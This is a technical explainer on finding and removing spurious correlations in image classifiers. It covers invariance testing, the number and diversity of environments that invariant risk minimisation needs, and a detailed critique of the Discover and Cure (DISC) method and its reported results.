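If the concepts are recorded as present or absent, a valid test of invariance is possible, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for discrete variables in general. If they are continuous, such as a detector's raw scores, the book proves that a test which limits false alarms for every possible distribution can do no better than random guessing at finding real changes. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves a version of this result for the problem here, testing whether the label depends on the inputs in the same way in two samples, and concludes that extra assumptions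 are necessary, for instance that the distributions are smooth. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) attributes the limit to a "blind spot" in the test, since for any real dependence there is a case without dependence that the test cannot distinguish from it. Converting scores to yes or no avoids this limit but changes what is being tested. If the label depends on *how* striped an animal is, "striped" may look unstable merely because one environment has bolder stripes.

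The practical remedy is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then to report the measured difference with a confidence interval. The table sets this margin at five percentage points. An analyst can call a concept stable for practical purposes only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

| Concept | Agreement in the two environments | Images per environment | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict |
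|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 80%, 90% | 1,000 | 6.9 to 13.1 | Unstable |
| Grass | 80%, 90% | 50 | −3.9 to 23.9 | Undecided |
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 1,000 | −3.8 to 3.8 | Stable within the margin |
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 50 | −17.0 to 17.0 | Undecided |
| Some other concept | 82%, 84% | 20,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Changes, but within the margin |

A plain significance test would give the second, third and fourth rows the same result, "no change", and would flag both the first and last rows.

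Confidence intervals for many concepts need the same correction as tests. With 224 concepts, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.7, and the interval for shape with 1,000 images widens to about ±7 points. Narrowing it to fit within the margin again takes about 2,000 images per environment, so confirming that one concept is stable can require several times as much data as detecting that another is unstable.

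All these figures hold only if the images are independent of one another. If 1,000 photographs consist of 50 bursts of 20 nearly identical shots, they carry little more information than 50 photographs, so the intervals should be calculated for 50. When images are grouped like this, the analyst should count herds, patients or camera sessions instead of images, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups.

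## How many environments are needed and how different they must be

Comparing environments can reveal a spurious concept only if its predictive power differs between them. If every cat appears with a bed, as in the example from Wu and colleagues, the data cannot separate the two, even if the photographs come from several cities.

This can happen even when the link is imperfect. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs from three cities. In each city, the bed agrees with the label in 95% of photographs, and the shape of the animal in 90%. The two concepts sometimes disagree, but neither percentage changes between cities, so both look invariant. More photographs would only narrow the confidence intervals around a difference of zero, and a fourth city with the same percentages would not help tell the concepts apart. ERM would rely more on the bed because it predicts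 the label better.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves this with a linear model in which each spurious feature equals the label times a strength, plus noise. If the strengths are the same in every environment, so is the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Then only outside information can help, such as photographs from a city where cats sleep on the floor, or a person's knowledge of what a cat is.

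### Counting environments in linear models

Most results on how many environments are needed assume linear models and unlimited data from each environment. They also assume that the algorithm receives inputs that mix the features together, as pixels do, rather than named concepts, so it has to consider every weighted combination of features.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove such a result for invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Let d be the number of input dimensions and r the rank of the learned representation, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. If there are more than

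d − r + d/r

environments in "linear general position", a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all possible environments. General position means roughly that no environment merely repeats what the others already reveal. Each new environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions. With d = 20, the theorem needs more than 21 environments if r is 4, and more than 12 if r is 10.

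*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a simpler condition for classification. The label is +1 or −1. Some features relate to it in the same way in every environment, while how strongly the spurious features relate to it depends on the environment. Apart from degenerate cases, the best solution to the IRM problem is the ideal invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

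| Invariant dimensions, out of 20 | Spurious dimensions | Environments needed, Arjovsky and colleagues | Environments needed, Rosenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 22 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 |

The table assumes that the representation keeps exactly the invariant dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the earlier theorem does not establish which rank IRM will choose. They add that the number of environments it requires grows with the number of input dimensions, such as pixels, even if the images vary in only a few ways. Their own condition is not much easier to meet, and they expect real problems to have far fewer environments than spurious dimensions. For nonlinear features, they show that IRM can fail unless the training environments cover nearly the whole range of possible environments.

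### Two shortcuts that cancel out

A small example shows why the number of environments needed depends on the number of spurious dimensions. Suppose photographs of cows are labelled +1 and photographs of camels −1, and a program scores each photograph for grass and for blue sky. Each score is the label times a strength, plus independent noise with variance 1. The coefficients below are the best logistic regression weights for predicting the label from the grass score alone, the sky score alone, or the sum of the two.

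| Environment | Strength of grass | Strength of sky | Coefficient, grass | Coefficient, sky | Coefficient, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Third, option A | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Third, option B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Grass and sky are each unstable across the first two environments, but their sum is perfectly stable. The sum also predicts the label with 98% accuracy in both environments, so an algorithm searching for an accurate and invariant combination could well choose it. In an environment where both associations are reversed, with strengths of −1 and −2, the sum would be right less than 2% of the time.

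Each environment adds one equation that the weights of such a combination must satisfy. Two weights can generally satisfy two equations but not three, so a third environment normally exposes the sum. Option B does this, but option A doesn't, because the rise in grass again exactly offsets the fall in sky. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove their lower bound. They also show that, if the shortcuts are strong enough, a predictor built entirely from spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and beat the ideal invariant predictor in training.

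*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) reports this threshold in only one of its experiments. The test problems had five spurious dimensions and between two and ten environments. In a classification problem where the spurious features separated the classes more widely than the invariant ones, IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, did no better than guessing with three environments but came close to the optimum with about six. In a regression problem with causes and effects of the target as inputs, three environments were nearly enough, and adding spurious dimensions did no harm. In a problem modelled on cows and camels, ERM outperformed IRMv1.

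Such cancellation is less of a risk when an analyst checks named concepts one at a time, since two environments are enough for grass and sky to each fail the check. The risk is higher if the list of concepts contains mixtures, such as "outdoor scene" or an unnamed unit of a sparse autoencoder, or if an algorithm learns its own features.

### Why two environments can be enough

IRM is often tested on problems with few spurious directions. In the coloured digits, colour is the only one, so even the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires just two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspect that in these problems, only the right representation can predict the label in the same way in both environments.

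Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for a version of the coloured digits with one bit of input for the digit and one for the colour, any two environments with different colour strengths determine the complete set of invariant predictors. The same is true of almost any pair of environments if there are finitely many inputs and labels and their probabilities are analytic functions (very smooth functions, such as polynomials) of some underlying parameters. The average label given a representation is then analytic too, so it is either the same in every environment or different for almost every pair. Since there are only finitely many representations, almost every pair rules out all those that aren't invariant.

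Smoothness of this kind is a strong assumption. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that varies continuously, but not analytically, with a parameter between 0 and 1. Even someone with data from every environment whose parameter is below 1/4 cannot tell which predictors are invariant in the rest. Similarly, a shortcut can predict equally well in every hospital in one country and fail abroad.

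Their results also assume exact knowledge of each distribution. When they shifted the error rates of digit and colour in three environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, a strict form of IRM found only the predictor that ignores its input.

Other methods need fewer environments than IRM because they use more of the data. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) use the same model as Rosenfeld and colleagues. For each class, they compute the covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together, in two environments and subtract one matrix from the other. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices, so they cancel, leaving only the spurious directions. Two environments are therefore enough for any number of spurious dimensions, as long as the variance of the spurious features differs between the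 two environments.

This works so well because a single number in the model sets the variance of every spurious feature, so changing that number reveals them all. A second method from Wang and colleagues compares class averages and needs fewer environments when there are more classes. With 16 spurious dimensions and four classes, it needs five.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the covariances of the spurious features to vary in a more general, partly random way. Its algorithm works in rounds, each with a fresh group of environments, and keeps only the directions whose covariance given the label matches across the group's environments. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. The number of environments the algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, while IRM still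 needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions.

These methods assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. This assumption suits anti-causal tasks, where the label causes the features, as a tumour causes its shadow. It fails if, say, cows are photographed from further away in one country than in another.

### A measure of environment diversity

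In theory, two nearly identical environments count as two. With finite data they are worth little more than one, so it matters how far apart they are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* measures this with a separation parameter, γ. For given values x of the invariant features, let Δⱼ(x) be the difference between the highest and lowest average of spurious feature j across environments. Then

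γ = √E[maxⱼ Δⱼ(x)²]

where the maximum picks out the spurious feature that moves most and E averages over x. In the model with strengths, γ is proportional to the largest change in any single strength. If nothing changes, γ is 0.

A large γ does not guarantee that the environments expose every shortcut. In the grass and sky example, the largest change in a strength is 1 with the first two environments. Adding option A raises it to 2 without exposing the sum, while adding option B exposes the sum but leaves the largest change at 1.

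The paper therefore uses a second quantity. Let μₑ be the list of strengths in environment e, and define the matrix

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all pairs of environments. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures how much the environments vary in the direction where they vary least. It is 0 for the first two environments, still 0 with option A, and 1 with option B.

With |E| environments, the differences between them span at most |E| − 1 directions. If k of the d dimensions are invariant, covering the d − k spurious directions takes at least d − k + 1 environments. For d = 20 and k = 4, this is 17, which matches the count from Rosenfeld and colleagues. According to the paper, fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

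### How diversity affects the amount of data

If the environments cover every spurious direction about as well as γ suggests, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

n* = k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so it reflects how much there is to learn. When the number of examples per environment, n, is well above n*, some method can recover the invariant features with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²). When n is well below n*, the worst-case error of any method stays above a fixed level.

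Halving γ quadruples the data needed. If 500 examples per environment are enough at γ = 0.4, then 2,000 are needed at γ = 0.2. Doubling the number of environments halves the number of examples needed from each, so the total stays the same. Once the environments cover every direction, extra ones reduce the total only if they are more different from the others. The constant of proportionality is unknown in practice, so the formula is useful for comparing two data collection plans but not for setting a sample size.

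### Enough data but too much computation

Even with sufficient data and diversity, finding the invariant features may take too long. The paper starts from a hypothetical problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few variables among many. It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can find this combination, although an exhaustive search could find it from a moderate number of examples. It then adds one spurious feature to each example and varies the feature's strength between environments. The construction needs only two environments. Finding the invariant direction requires finding the hidden combination, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it under this assumption, even though the data determine the answer.

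The result depends on the assumed problem being hard. The planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network motivates this assumption, but the paper does not claim that the assumption follows directly from existing results based on that problem. Finding anything predictive at all is also difficult. The spurious feature is a single extra variable, and its correlation with the label reveals it.

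The NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues, described earlier, is firmer because it assumes only that P ≠ NP, and more relevant because it concerns finding an invariant predictor rather than an accurate one. They also show that the problem stays hard when the environments differ enough to leave only one invariant solution. Under the same assumption, even a reasonably accurate estimate is intractable in the worst case. More diverse environments can therefore determine the solution without making it feasible to compute.

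Both results concern worst cases. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* lists several conditions that make the search feasible, such as a clear gap between the correlation ranges of stable and unstable features. It suggests that common benchmarks with one strong shortcut roughly satisfy this condition.

### Experiments with artificial data

The paper's artificial datasets have four environments and 20 features, four of them invariant, unless the experiment varies one of these numbers. The score is the share of the invariant features among those the method selects.

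| What changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| γ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Sample size rises from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features fall from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio rises from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing four of the 20 features at random would score 0.20 on average, so at γ = 0.1 the method learned nothing about which features were invariant. The other rows start from much higher scores, so the gains are not directly comparable.

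Four environments are far fewer than the 17 that the paper's theorem requires for 16 spurious dimensions. Selection could still succeed because each feature was a separate column that a method could check individually, rather than part of a mixture. The experiment therefore supports the idea that diverse environments help when the concepts are already listed and named, but it does not test the theorem.

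On harder artificial problems, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. With the dataset held fixed, accuracy rose steadily from simple filtering to greedy selection, to beam search (which keeps several candidate sets at once), and finally to exhaustive search. Exhaustive search is easy with 20 features, since there are only 4,845 ways to choose four of them, but with 224 concepts there are about 102 million ways to choose four.

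### Experiments with images

The paper also used coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious concept. The table gives worst-group accuracy at low and high "diversity". Group DRO minimises the model's error on the group where it does worst.

| Dataset | ERM, low to high | IRM, low to high | Group DRO, low to high |
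|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% to 76% | 61% to 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | 76% to 89% | 82% to 90% | 85% to 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% to 84% | 74% to 86% | 79% to 87% |

Every method improves from the low-diversity setting to the high one, but for CelebA and Waterbirds this is weak evidence that diversity helps. All environments shared a spurious bias of 0.9 in the low setting, and the high setting reduced this shared bias to 0. This made the shortcut weaker as well as more variable, and a weaker shortcut helps any classifier. ERM, which ignores the environments, gained 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds. IRM relies on differences between environments and should benefit most when they grow, yet its lead over ERM shrank from six points to one on CelebA and from six to two on Waterbirds.

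The coloured digits are a better test, because there the researchers varied how much the environments differed in how often colour disagreed with the label. As this difference increased, IRM's lead over ERM grew slightly, from seven points at γ = 0, where the environments were identical, to eight. In theory, IRM should have no lead at γ = 0. If all environments have the same distribution, the best classifier for the pooled data is also the best for each one, so IRM and ERM should arrive at the same solution. The lead there may come from some side effect of IRM's penalty on training, and much of the lead at high diversity could have the same origin.

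Sample size also had a large effect. At γ = 0.4, IRM's accuracy on out-of-distribution data rose from 72% with 500 training images to 91% with 2,000, while a model trained on grey images rose from 82% to 93%. The paper links the narrowing gap between the two to the critical sample size. But the gap narrowed just as quickly for ERM, which rose from 69% to 90%, so the narrowing is not specific to methods designed to find invariance.

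### Checking diversity before collecting more data

The paper's practical proposal is a diagnostic that needs only an ordinary model:

1. Train a classifier by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Record its features for each example, taken from the last layer before the output.
3. Compute each feature's correlation range across environments, as in the quick check described earlier.
4. Take the median of these ranges.

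The median was 0.12 in the low setting and 0.45 in the high setting for coloured digits, 0.18 and 0.38 for CelebA, and 0.22 and 0.42 for Waterbirds. The paper sets no threshold for a low value. Higher medians went with better worst-group accuracy, but the comparison covers only six settings, and four of them have the problem with bias strength.

The features should come from the ERM model, not from one trained by IRM, because a low median for IRM features can be a sign that training succeeded. As the IRM model learned to ignore colour, the median for its features fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%.

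A median can also miss a shortcut that affects a minority of features. If 100 of 512 features track colour and have a range of 0.5, while the rest have a range of 0.03, the median is 0.03. The paper's guarantee for the diagnostic assumes that at least half of the spurious features vary substantially, so it helps to check the largest ranges too.

Chance has the opposite effect, because small samples inflate every range. An analyst can estimate this effect by repeatedly shuffling the environment labels among the examples and recomputing the median. If the median with the real labels is no higher than the shuffled medians, the environments show no detectable diversity.

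When the value is low, the paper recommends collecting data from more diverse environments before adding more from similar ones. The most useful new environment is one where the suspected shortcut is weak or reversed. In the two-country example, the grass rule is right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. Replacing the second country with one where the rule is right only 30% of the time would widen the gap from 10 percentage points to 50, so detecting it would take about one-seventeenth as many images. If no such place exists, the analyst can create a suitable environment by pasting animals onto new backgrounds.

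If the value is adequate but results are still poor, the formula for n* suggests that more examples or fewer features would help. If accuracy keeps improving with a more thorough search of the same data, computation is probably the limiting factor, and shortening the list of candidate concepts will help more than adding environments.

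## Discover and Cure: a full procedure for image classifiers

Discover and Cure (DISC), which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, combines most of the steps described so far into one training procedure. It builds its own concepts and environments, scores each concept for instability, and alters the training images to reduce the classifier's reliance on the unstable ones. It repeats the scoring and altering throughout training because a model that stops using one shortcut may start using another.

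### Building the concepts and environments

The procedure needs a bank of concepts and a classifier already trained by ERM. The bank has 224 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, nature, city, household, and a mixed group that includes animals and body parts. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated 200 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using the concept's name as the prompt. They prefer generated images because photographs can bring in correlations of their own. For example, pictures of trees in one collection they looked at often had people in them. The analyst picks the categories that could plausibly occur in a dataset, which for skin images were only colours and textures.

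The classifier consists of an encoder g, which turns an image x into a list of activations g(x), and a final linear layer, which turns the activations into a score for each class. For each concept, DISC fits a CAV on 150 of the concept's images and 150 images of other concepts. It refits the CAVs during training because the encoder keeps changing.

DISC makes environments out of the training data as follows:

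1. Run every training image through the ERM model and record its activations and predictions.
2. Within each class, sort the images into k clusters on the basis of these records.
3. Join one cluster from each class, chosen at random, to form an environment, so that no environment lacks a class.
4. Keep the clusters, but redraw the combinations in each pass through the data.

Discover and Cure used two clusters for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, and three for the other datasets. In the MetaShift training data, cats appear with sofas or beds, and dogs appear with benches or bikes. If the clustering works, one environment might contain cats on beds and dogs with bikes, while the other might contain cats on sofas and dogs with benches.

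### Concept sensitivity

For each environment j, DISC computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights ω of the final layer:

Mⱼ = ∇ω Eⱼ[loss(f(x), y)]

Mⱼ has one row for each class. A training step on environment j alone would move the weights in the direction −Mⱼ. For a concept with CAV v, DISC projects the row for class c onto v:

Tⱼ,c = v · Mⱼ,c

Discover and Cure assigns the concept to a "dominant class", the class c with the largest sum of Tⱼ,c over all environments. The concept sensitivity S is the variance of Tⱼ,c across environments for that class.

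The idea is that if beds appear with cats in only some environments, training on those environments would change how the "cat" weights respond to beds more than training on the others would. In slides for a talk on the method, Wu and colleagues add that each concept's importance to an ideal model would be the same in every subset of the data.

### What the score measures

The formula becomes easier to interpret with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Let p_c(x) be the model's probability for class c, and let y_c be 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for class c is p_c(x) − y_c, and that score is linear in g(x), so

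Mⱼ,c = Eⱼ[(p_c(x) − y_c) g(x)]

Tⱼ,c = Eⱼ[(p_c(x) − y_c) a(x)], where a(x) = v · g(x)

Here a(x) is how strongly the concept is active in the image. Each projection is therefore the model's error multiplied by the concept's activation, averaged over the environment. It splits into two parts:

Tⱼ,c = Covⱼ(p_c − y_c, a) + Eⱼ[p_c − y_c] · Eⱼ[a]

The covariance is positive if the model tends to overestimate class c where the concept is present. The other part has little to do with the concept. It is nonzero whenever the model over- or underestimates class c in the environment as a whole, which can happen just because the class is more common there. Subtracting the concept's average activation in each environment removes this part. The sensitivity then shows whether the model's errors covary with the concept differently across environments.

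The table illustrates this with the cows and camels, using the two countries as environments. A concept's activation is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. One model uses grass and body shape in the way that works best on the pooled data, and the other uses only body shape.

| Model | Concept | T for "cow", first country | T for "cow", second country | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and shape | Grass | 0.021 | −0.021 | 0.00046 |
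| Grass and shape | Shape | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00006 |
| Shape only | Grass | −0.113 | −0.150 | 0.00035 |
| Shape only | Shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For animals on grass in the first country, the model that uses both concepts gives "cow" an average probability of 84.3%, but only 80% are cows. For animals on grass in the second country, the average is 85.7%, but 90% are cows. Multiplying the errors by the concept reveals this difference in errors between the countries, which the test of average residuals did not detect.

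Grass scores about eight times as high as shape, as it should. Shape also scores above zero, even though its relation to the label is the same in both countries. Most cow-shaped animals stand on grass, so the errors that grass causes also show up among them. A positive sensitivity is therefore not enough to call a concept unstable, at least while the model relies on a different concept that is unstable.

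The sensitivity score cannot replace a direct test of whether a model uses a concept. Wu and colleagues interpret a fall in sensitivity as a sign that the model is relying less on a concept. On skin images, the average sensitivity of the three highest-scoring concepts fell almost to zero under DISC, while under ERM it rose and stayed high. But sensitivity can be high for a concept the model doesn't use. The shape-only model in the third row ignores grass completely, yet its sensitivity for grass is still three-quarters of the first model's, because its errors are more strongly associated with grass in one country than in the other. Sensitivity can also be zero for a concept the model does use, because a model that fits every training image with full confidence makes no errors, and all its sensitivities are then zero.

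### The cure

DISC tries to break the link between a concept and its dominant class by adding the concept to the other classes. For each class, it draws concepts with a probability proportional to their sensitivity, from among those that the class dominates. It then blends an image x_c of the chosen concept into an image x from a different class:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x_c

The label of x stays the same, and the weight λ is random with a mean of one half. If "bed" is a spurious concept for "cat", the model trains on dog pictures overlaid with beds, still labelled "dog". Wu and colleagues chose this method over deleting beds from the cat pictures because removing spurious features can add noise and lead to overfitting.

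DISC has no threshold below which it leaves a concept alone. The bank includes "cat" and "dog", and the MetaShift experiments used all six categories. If "cat" has some sensitivity, as body shape does in the table, DISC may blend cats into pictures labelled "dog".

The cure also depends on assigning each concept to the right class, which depends on the sign of the gradient. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and beds appear in 80% of the cat pictures and 20% of the dog pictures. A model that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of 0.5. For "bed", the projection on the "cat" row is 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.15, and on the "dog" row it is 0.15. The formula as printed picks the larger value, so it would assign "bed" to "dog", blend beds into pictures of cats and strengthen the shortcut.

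Using −Mⱼ instead gives the right answer. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the negative gradient, as does the verbal explanation, which refers to the weights after an update. The variance is the same with either sign, but anyone reimplementing the method from the main formula should flip the sign before choosing the class.

Even the negative gradient can fail if the model already relies too much on beds. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 95% with a bed and 5% without, the projection on the "cat" row is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.075, so the negative gradient now picks "dog". Since the labels are known, checking which class has the higher average activation for the concept avoids the problem.

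### Results in 2023

Wu and colleagues tested DISC on four datasets, running each experiment three times. The test photographs in MetaShift show cats and dogs with shelves, which never appear in training. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, grouped by world region. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, either harmless or melanoma, with seven possible distractions such as hairs, rulers and ink marks. Its training sets exaggerate the correlations between these distractions and the diagnosis, and its test sets reverse them.

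The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets and AUROC for ISIC. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the images that the first one misclassified.

| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| ERM with data augmentation | 65.7% | 76.4% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
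| IRM | 64.7% | 75.6% | 30.0% | 45.5% |
| JTT | 64.6% | 86.7% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| Group DRO | 66.0% | 90.6% | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

DISC's clearest successes were on MetaShift, where it beat the best baseline by 7.5 points, and on ISIC, where it beat IRM by 9.6. But the MetaShift test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so the sampling error on an accuracy of 73.5% is five or six points either way. The paper's error margin of 1.4 points reflects only the variation between training runs. On ISIC, random guessing would score 50%. The baselines all scored below that because they had learned correlations that were reversed in the test set, and DISC scored only slightly above it.

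On Waterbirds, DISC came second to Group DRO. On FMoW, it beat ERM with augmentation by 0.4 points, which is less than the 1.8-point variation between DISC's own runs.

The paper's text is more favourable to DISC than its table in two places. The text gives DISC a 2.7-point lead over JTT on Waterbirds, but the lead in the table is 2.0 points. The text also describes DISC's average accuracy on FMoW as the best, but the table shows 53.9% for DISC and 55.5% for ERM with augmentation.

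The Waterbirds result also relied on group information, which DISC is supposed to do without. Two of the four combinations of bird and background are rare in that dataset, so Wu and colleagues gave the minority group more weight in training, which requires knowing which images belong to it. They did not need group information to train on the other datasets. Later comparisons classify DISC inconsistently. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* lists it as using group labels for both training and validation, while Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list it among methods that use none, which is wrong for Waterbirds.

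### How much the score contributes

To see which parts of DISC matter, Wu and colleagues replaced them one at a time. The measures are the same as before.

| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blends in random concept images | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Reweights images instead of blending | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| Computes sensitivity only once | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
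| Full DISC | 72.6% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

(The figure for full DISC on MetaShift is 0.9 points lower here than in the main results.)

The score made the most difference on MetaShift, where choosing concepts at random did no better than ordinary augmentation. It mattered much less on Waterbirds, where the version with random concepts was already 22 points above ERM and the score added less than three. On ISIC, random colours and textures were enough to beat IRM. Much of the benefit there may therefore come from training on varied, heavily altered images rather than from knowing which concepts are spurious.

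Computing sensitivity only once did worse than choosing at random on FMoW and ISIC. Wu and colleagues found that when they removed the correlations with the concepts that scored highest at the start, correlations with other concepts could become stronger.

### Rulers, stripes and missing concepts

On ISIC, we can compare the concepts DISC flagged as possibly spurious with distractions that people have annotated. The concepts with the highest total sensitivity were "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). The annotated distractions most strongly associated with the diagnosis included rulers (0.411 on Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1), ink (0.215) and gel bubbles (0.184). "Ruler" was not in the concept bank, but rulers have evenly spaced lines, which the model detects as stripes.

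This is encouraging, but the match was made after the fact, and some of the nearly 60 colours and textures on the list were bound to resemble something in the images. If "dotted" stands for gel bubbles, as seems natural, the order is also wrong, because the bubbles have the weakest association of the three. A mole can itself be dotted or streaky, so a doctor would need to look at the images before dismissing either concept.

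Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when the bank lacks the right concepts, by removing "sofa" and "bed" for MetaShift and "bamboo" and "forest" for Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Top three before | Top three after | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, "cat" | wrinkle, bed, curtain | fireplace, bedrooms, paisley | −0.2 points |
| Waterbirds, "landbird" | bamboo, forests, flowerpot | canopy, ground, plant | −0.9 points |

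The cure worked almost as well because the bank contained close substitutes such as "bedrooms" and "canopy". A shortcut with no similar concept in the bank would be a harder test.

The top three concepts were less stable than the accuracy. "Wrinkle", "curtain" and "flowerpot" stayed in the concept bank but dropped out of the top three. Removing other candidates cannot lower a concept's rank if the scores stay the same, so the scores must have changed between runs. An analyst who wants a list of suspected spurious concepts, and not just a better classifier, should run DISC several times and keep the concepts that recur.

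### Clusters are not recorded conditions

DISC's clusters break the rule for a valid split. The algorithm clusters each class separately, so the clusters depend directly on the label. In anti-causal tasks, they also depend on the label's effects, through the images. Clustering partly by prediction is similar to splitting the data by the reviewer's flag, which made body shape look unstable.

As a result, DISC can wrongly flag sound concepts. If the cat pictures differ mainly in whether the cat faces the camera or is curled up asleep, the clusters will divide them that way. Ears will then predict "cat" in one environment but not in the other, and DISC will treat "ear", which is in the concept bank, as suspect.

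Joining clusters at random can also give the environments different proportions of each class. MetaShift has 380 training images of cats with beds, 231 of cats with sofas, 145 of dogs with benches and 367 of dogs with bikes. If the clusters matched these groups exactly, joining beds with benches and sofas with bikes would create one environment with 72% cats and another with 39%. A concept that is equally active in every image carries no information about the label, but with an untrained model its projections on the "cat" row would be −0.22 and 0.11 times its activation, so their variance would be substantial. Weighting the classes equally in each environment, or subtracting average activations, would prevent this.

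The clusters on MetaShift matched the true groups well, but on Waterbirds they captured only part of the background. Wu and colleagues choose k by the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, and found that about three clusters per class usually worked best. They suggest that with more clusters, the score may start to pick up insignificant concepts.

The sensitivity formula does not need clusters. If the hospital or country each image came from is recorded, an analyst can use those as environments instead. The result is then evidence about how the concept behaves in the world, as long as the split is valid.

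### No test for chance

DISC ranks concepts without testing whether their sensitivities are larger than chance would produce. This matters because DISC estimates each gradient from a small batch of images. For the model in the earlier table that uses both grass and shape, a concept that is present in half of all images and unrelated to anything else has an expected sensitivity of about 0.0017 with two environments and 16 images from each (the batch size for training on MetaShift). That is nearly four times the true sensitivity for grass. Summing over many passes makes the total steadier but does not bring it to zero.

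With recorded environments, the remedy is to run the same shuffling check as for correlation ranges, but within each class. This check is much less informative for clusters, because the clustering algorithm separates images that look different, and any feature it used to separate them will pass.

### What the theorem assumes

Wu and colleagues also prove that, given enough training data, DISC converges exponentially fast in a linear model and, with high probability, has a lower test error than ERM. The model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Invariant concepts have the value yμ plus noise, where μ gives the strength of each. Spurious concepts have the value γ plus noise, where each entry of γ is 0 or 1 and depends on the class and environment. In the test data, γ is zero.

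One of the theorem's assumptions is that the variance of every spurious concept across environments exceeds some fixed positive number. The theorem therefore shows only that DISC can deal with spurious concepts that vary enough.

It also assumes that no spurious concept occurs in more than one class. MetaShift is built to satisfy this assumption, but the assumption fails for grass because some camels stand on grass.

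A less obvious assumption is that the strength of each invariant concept tends to zero as the number of invariant concepts grows. Without this, invariant concepts would have positive sensitivity too, for the same reason that body shape does in the table. In the proof, the variation in an invariant concept's projection between environments is proportional to its strength. The assumption is reasonable if many weak cues identify a cat, but not if a single concept, such as the animal's shape, provides most of the evidence.

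### Later methods

Most of DISC's successors drop the bank of named concepts. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) object in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* that a bank is expensive and limits discovery to the concepts it contains. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* presents CoBalT, which uses object-centric learning instead. CoBalT divides an image into about four parts and matches each part to the nearest entry in a small learned dictionary. Each entry is a concept, so an image can contain several.

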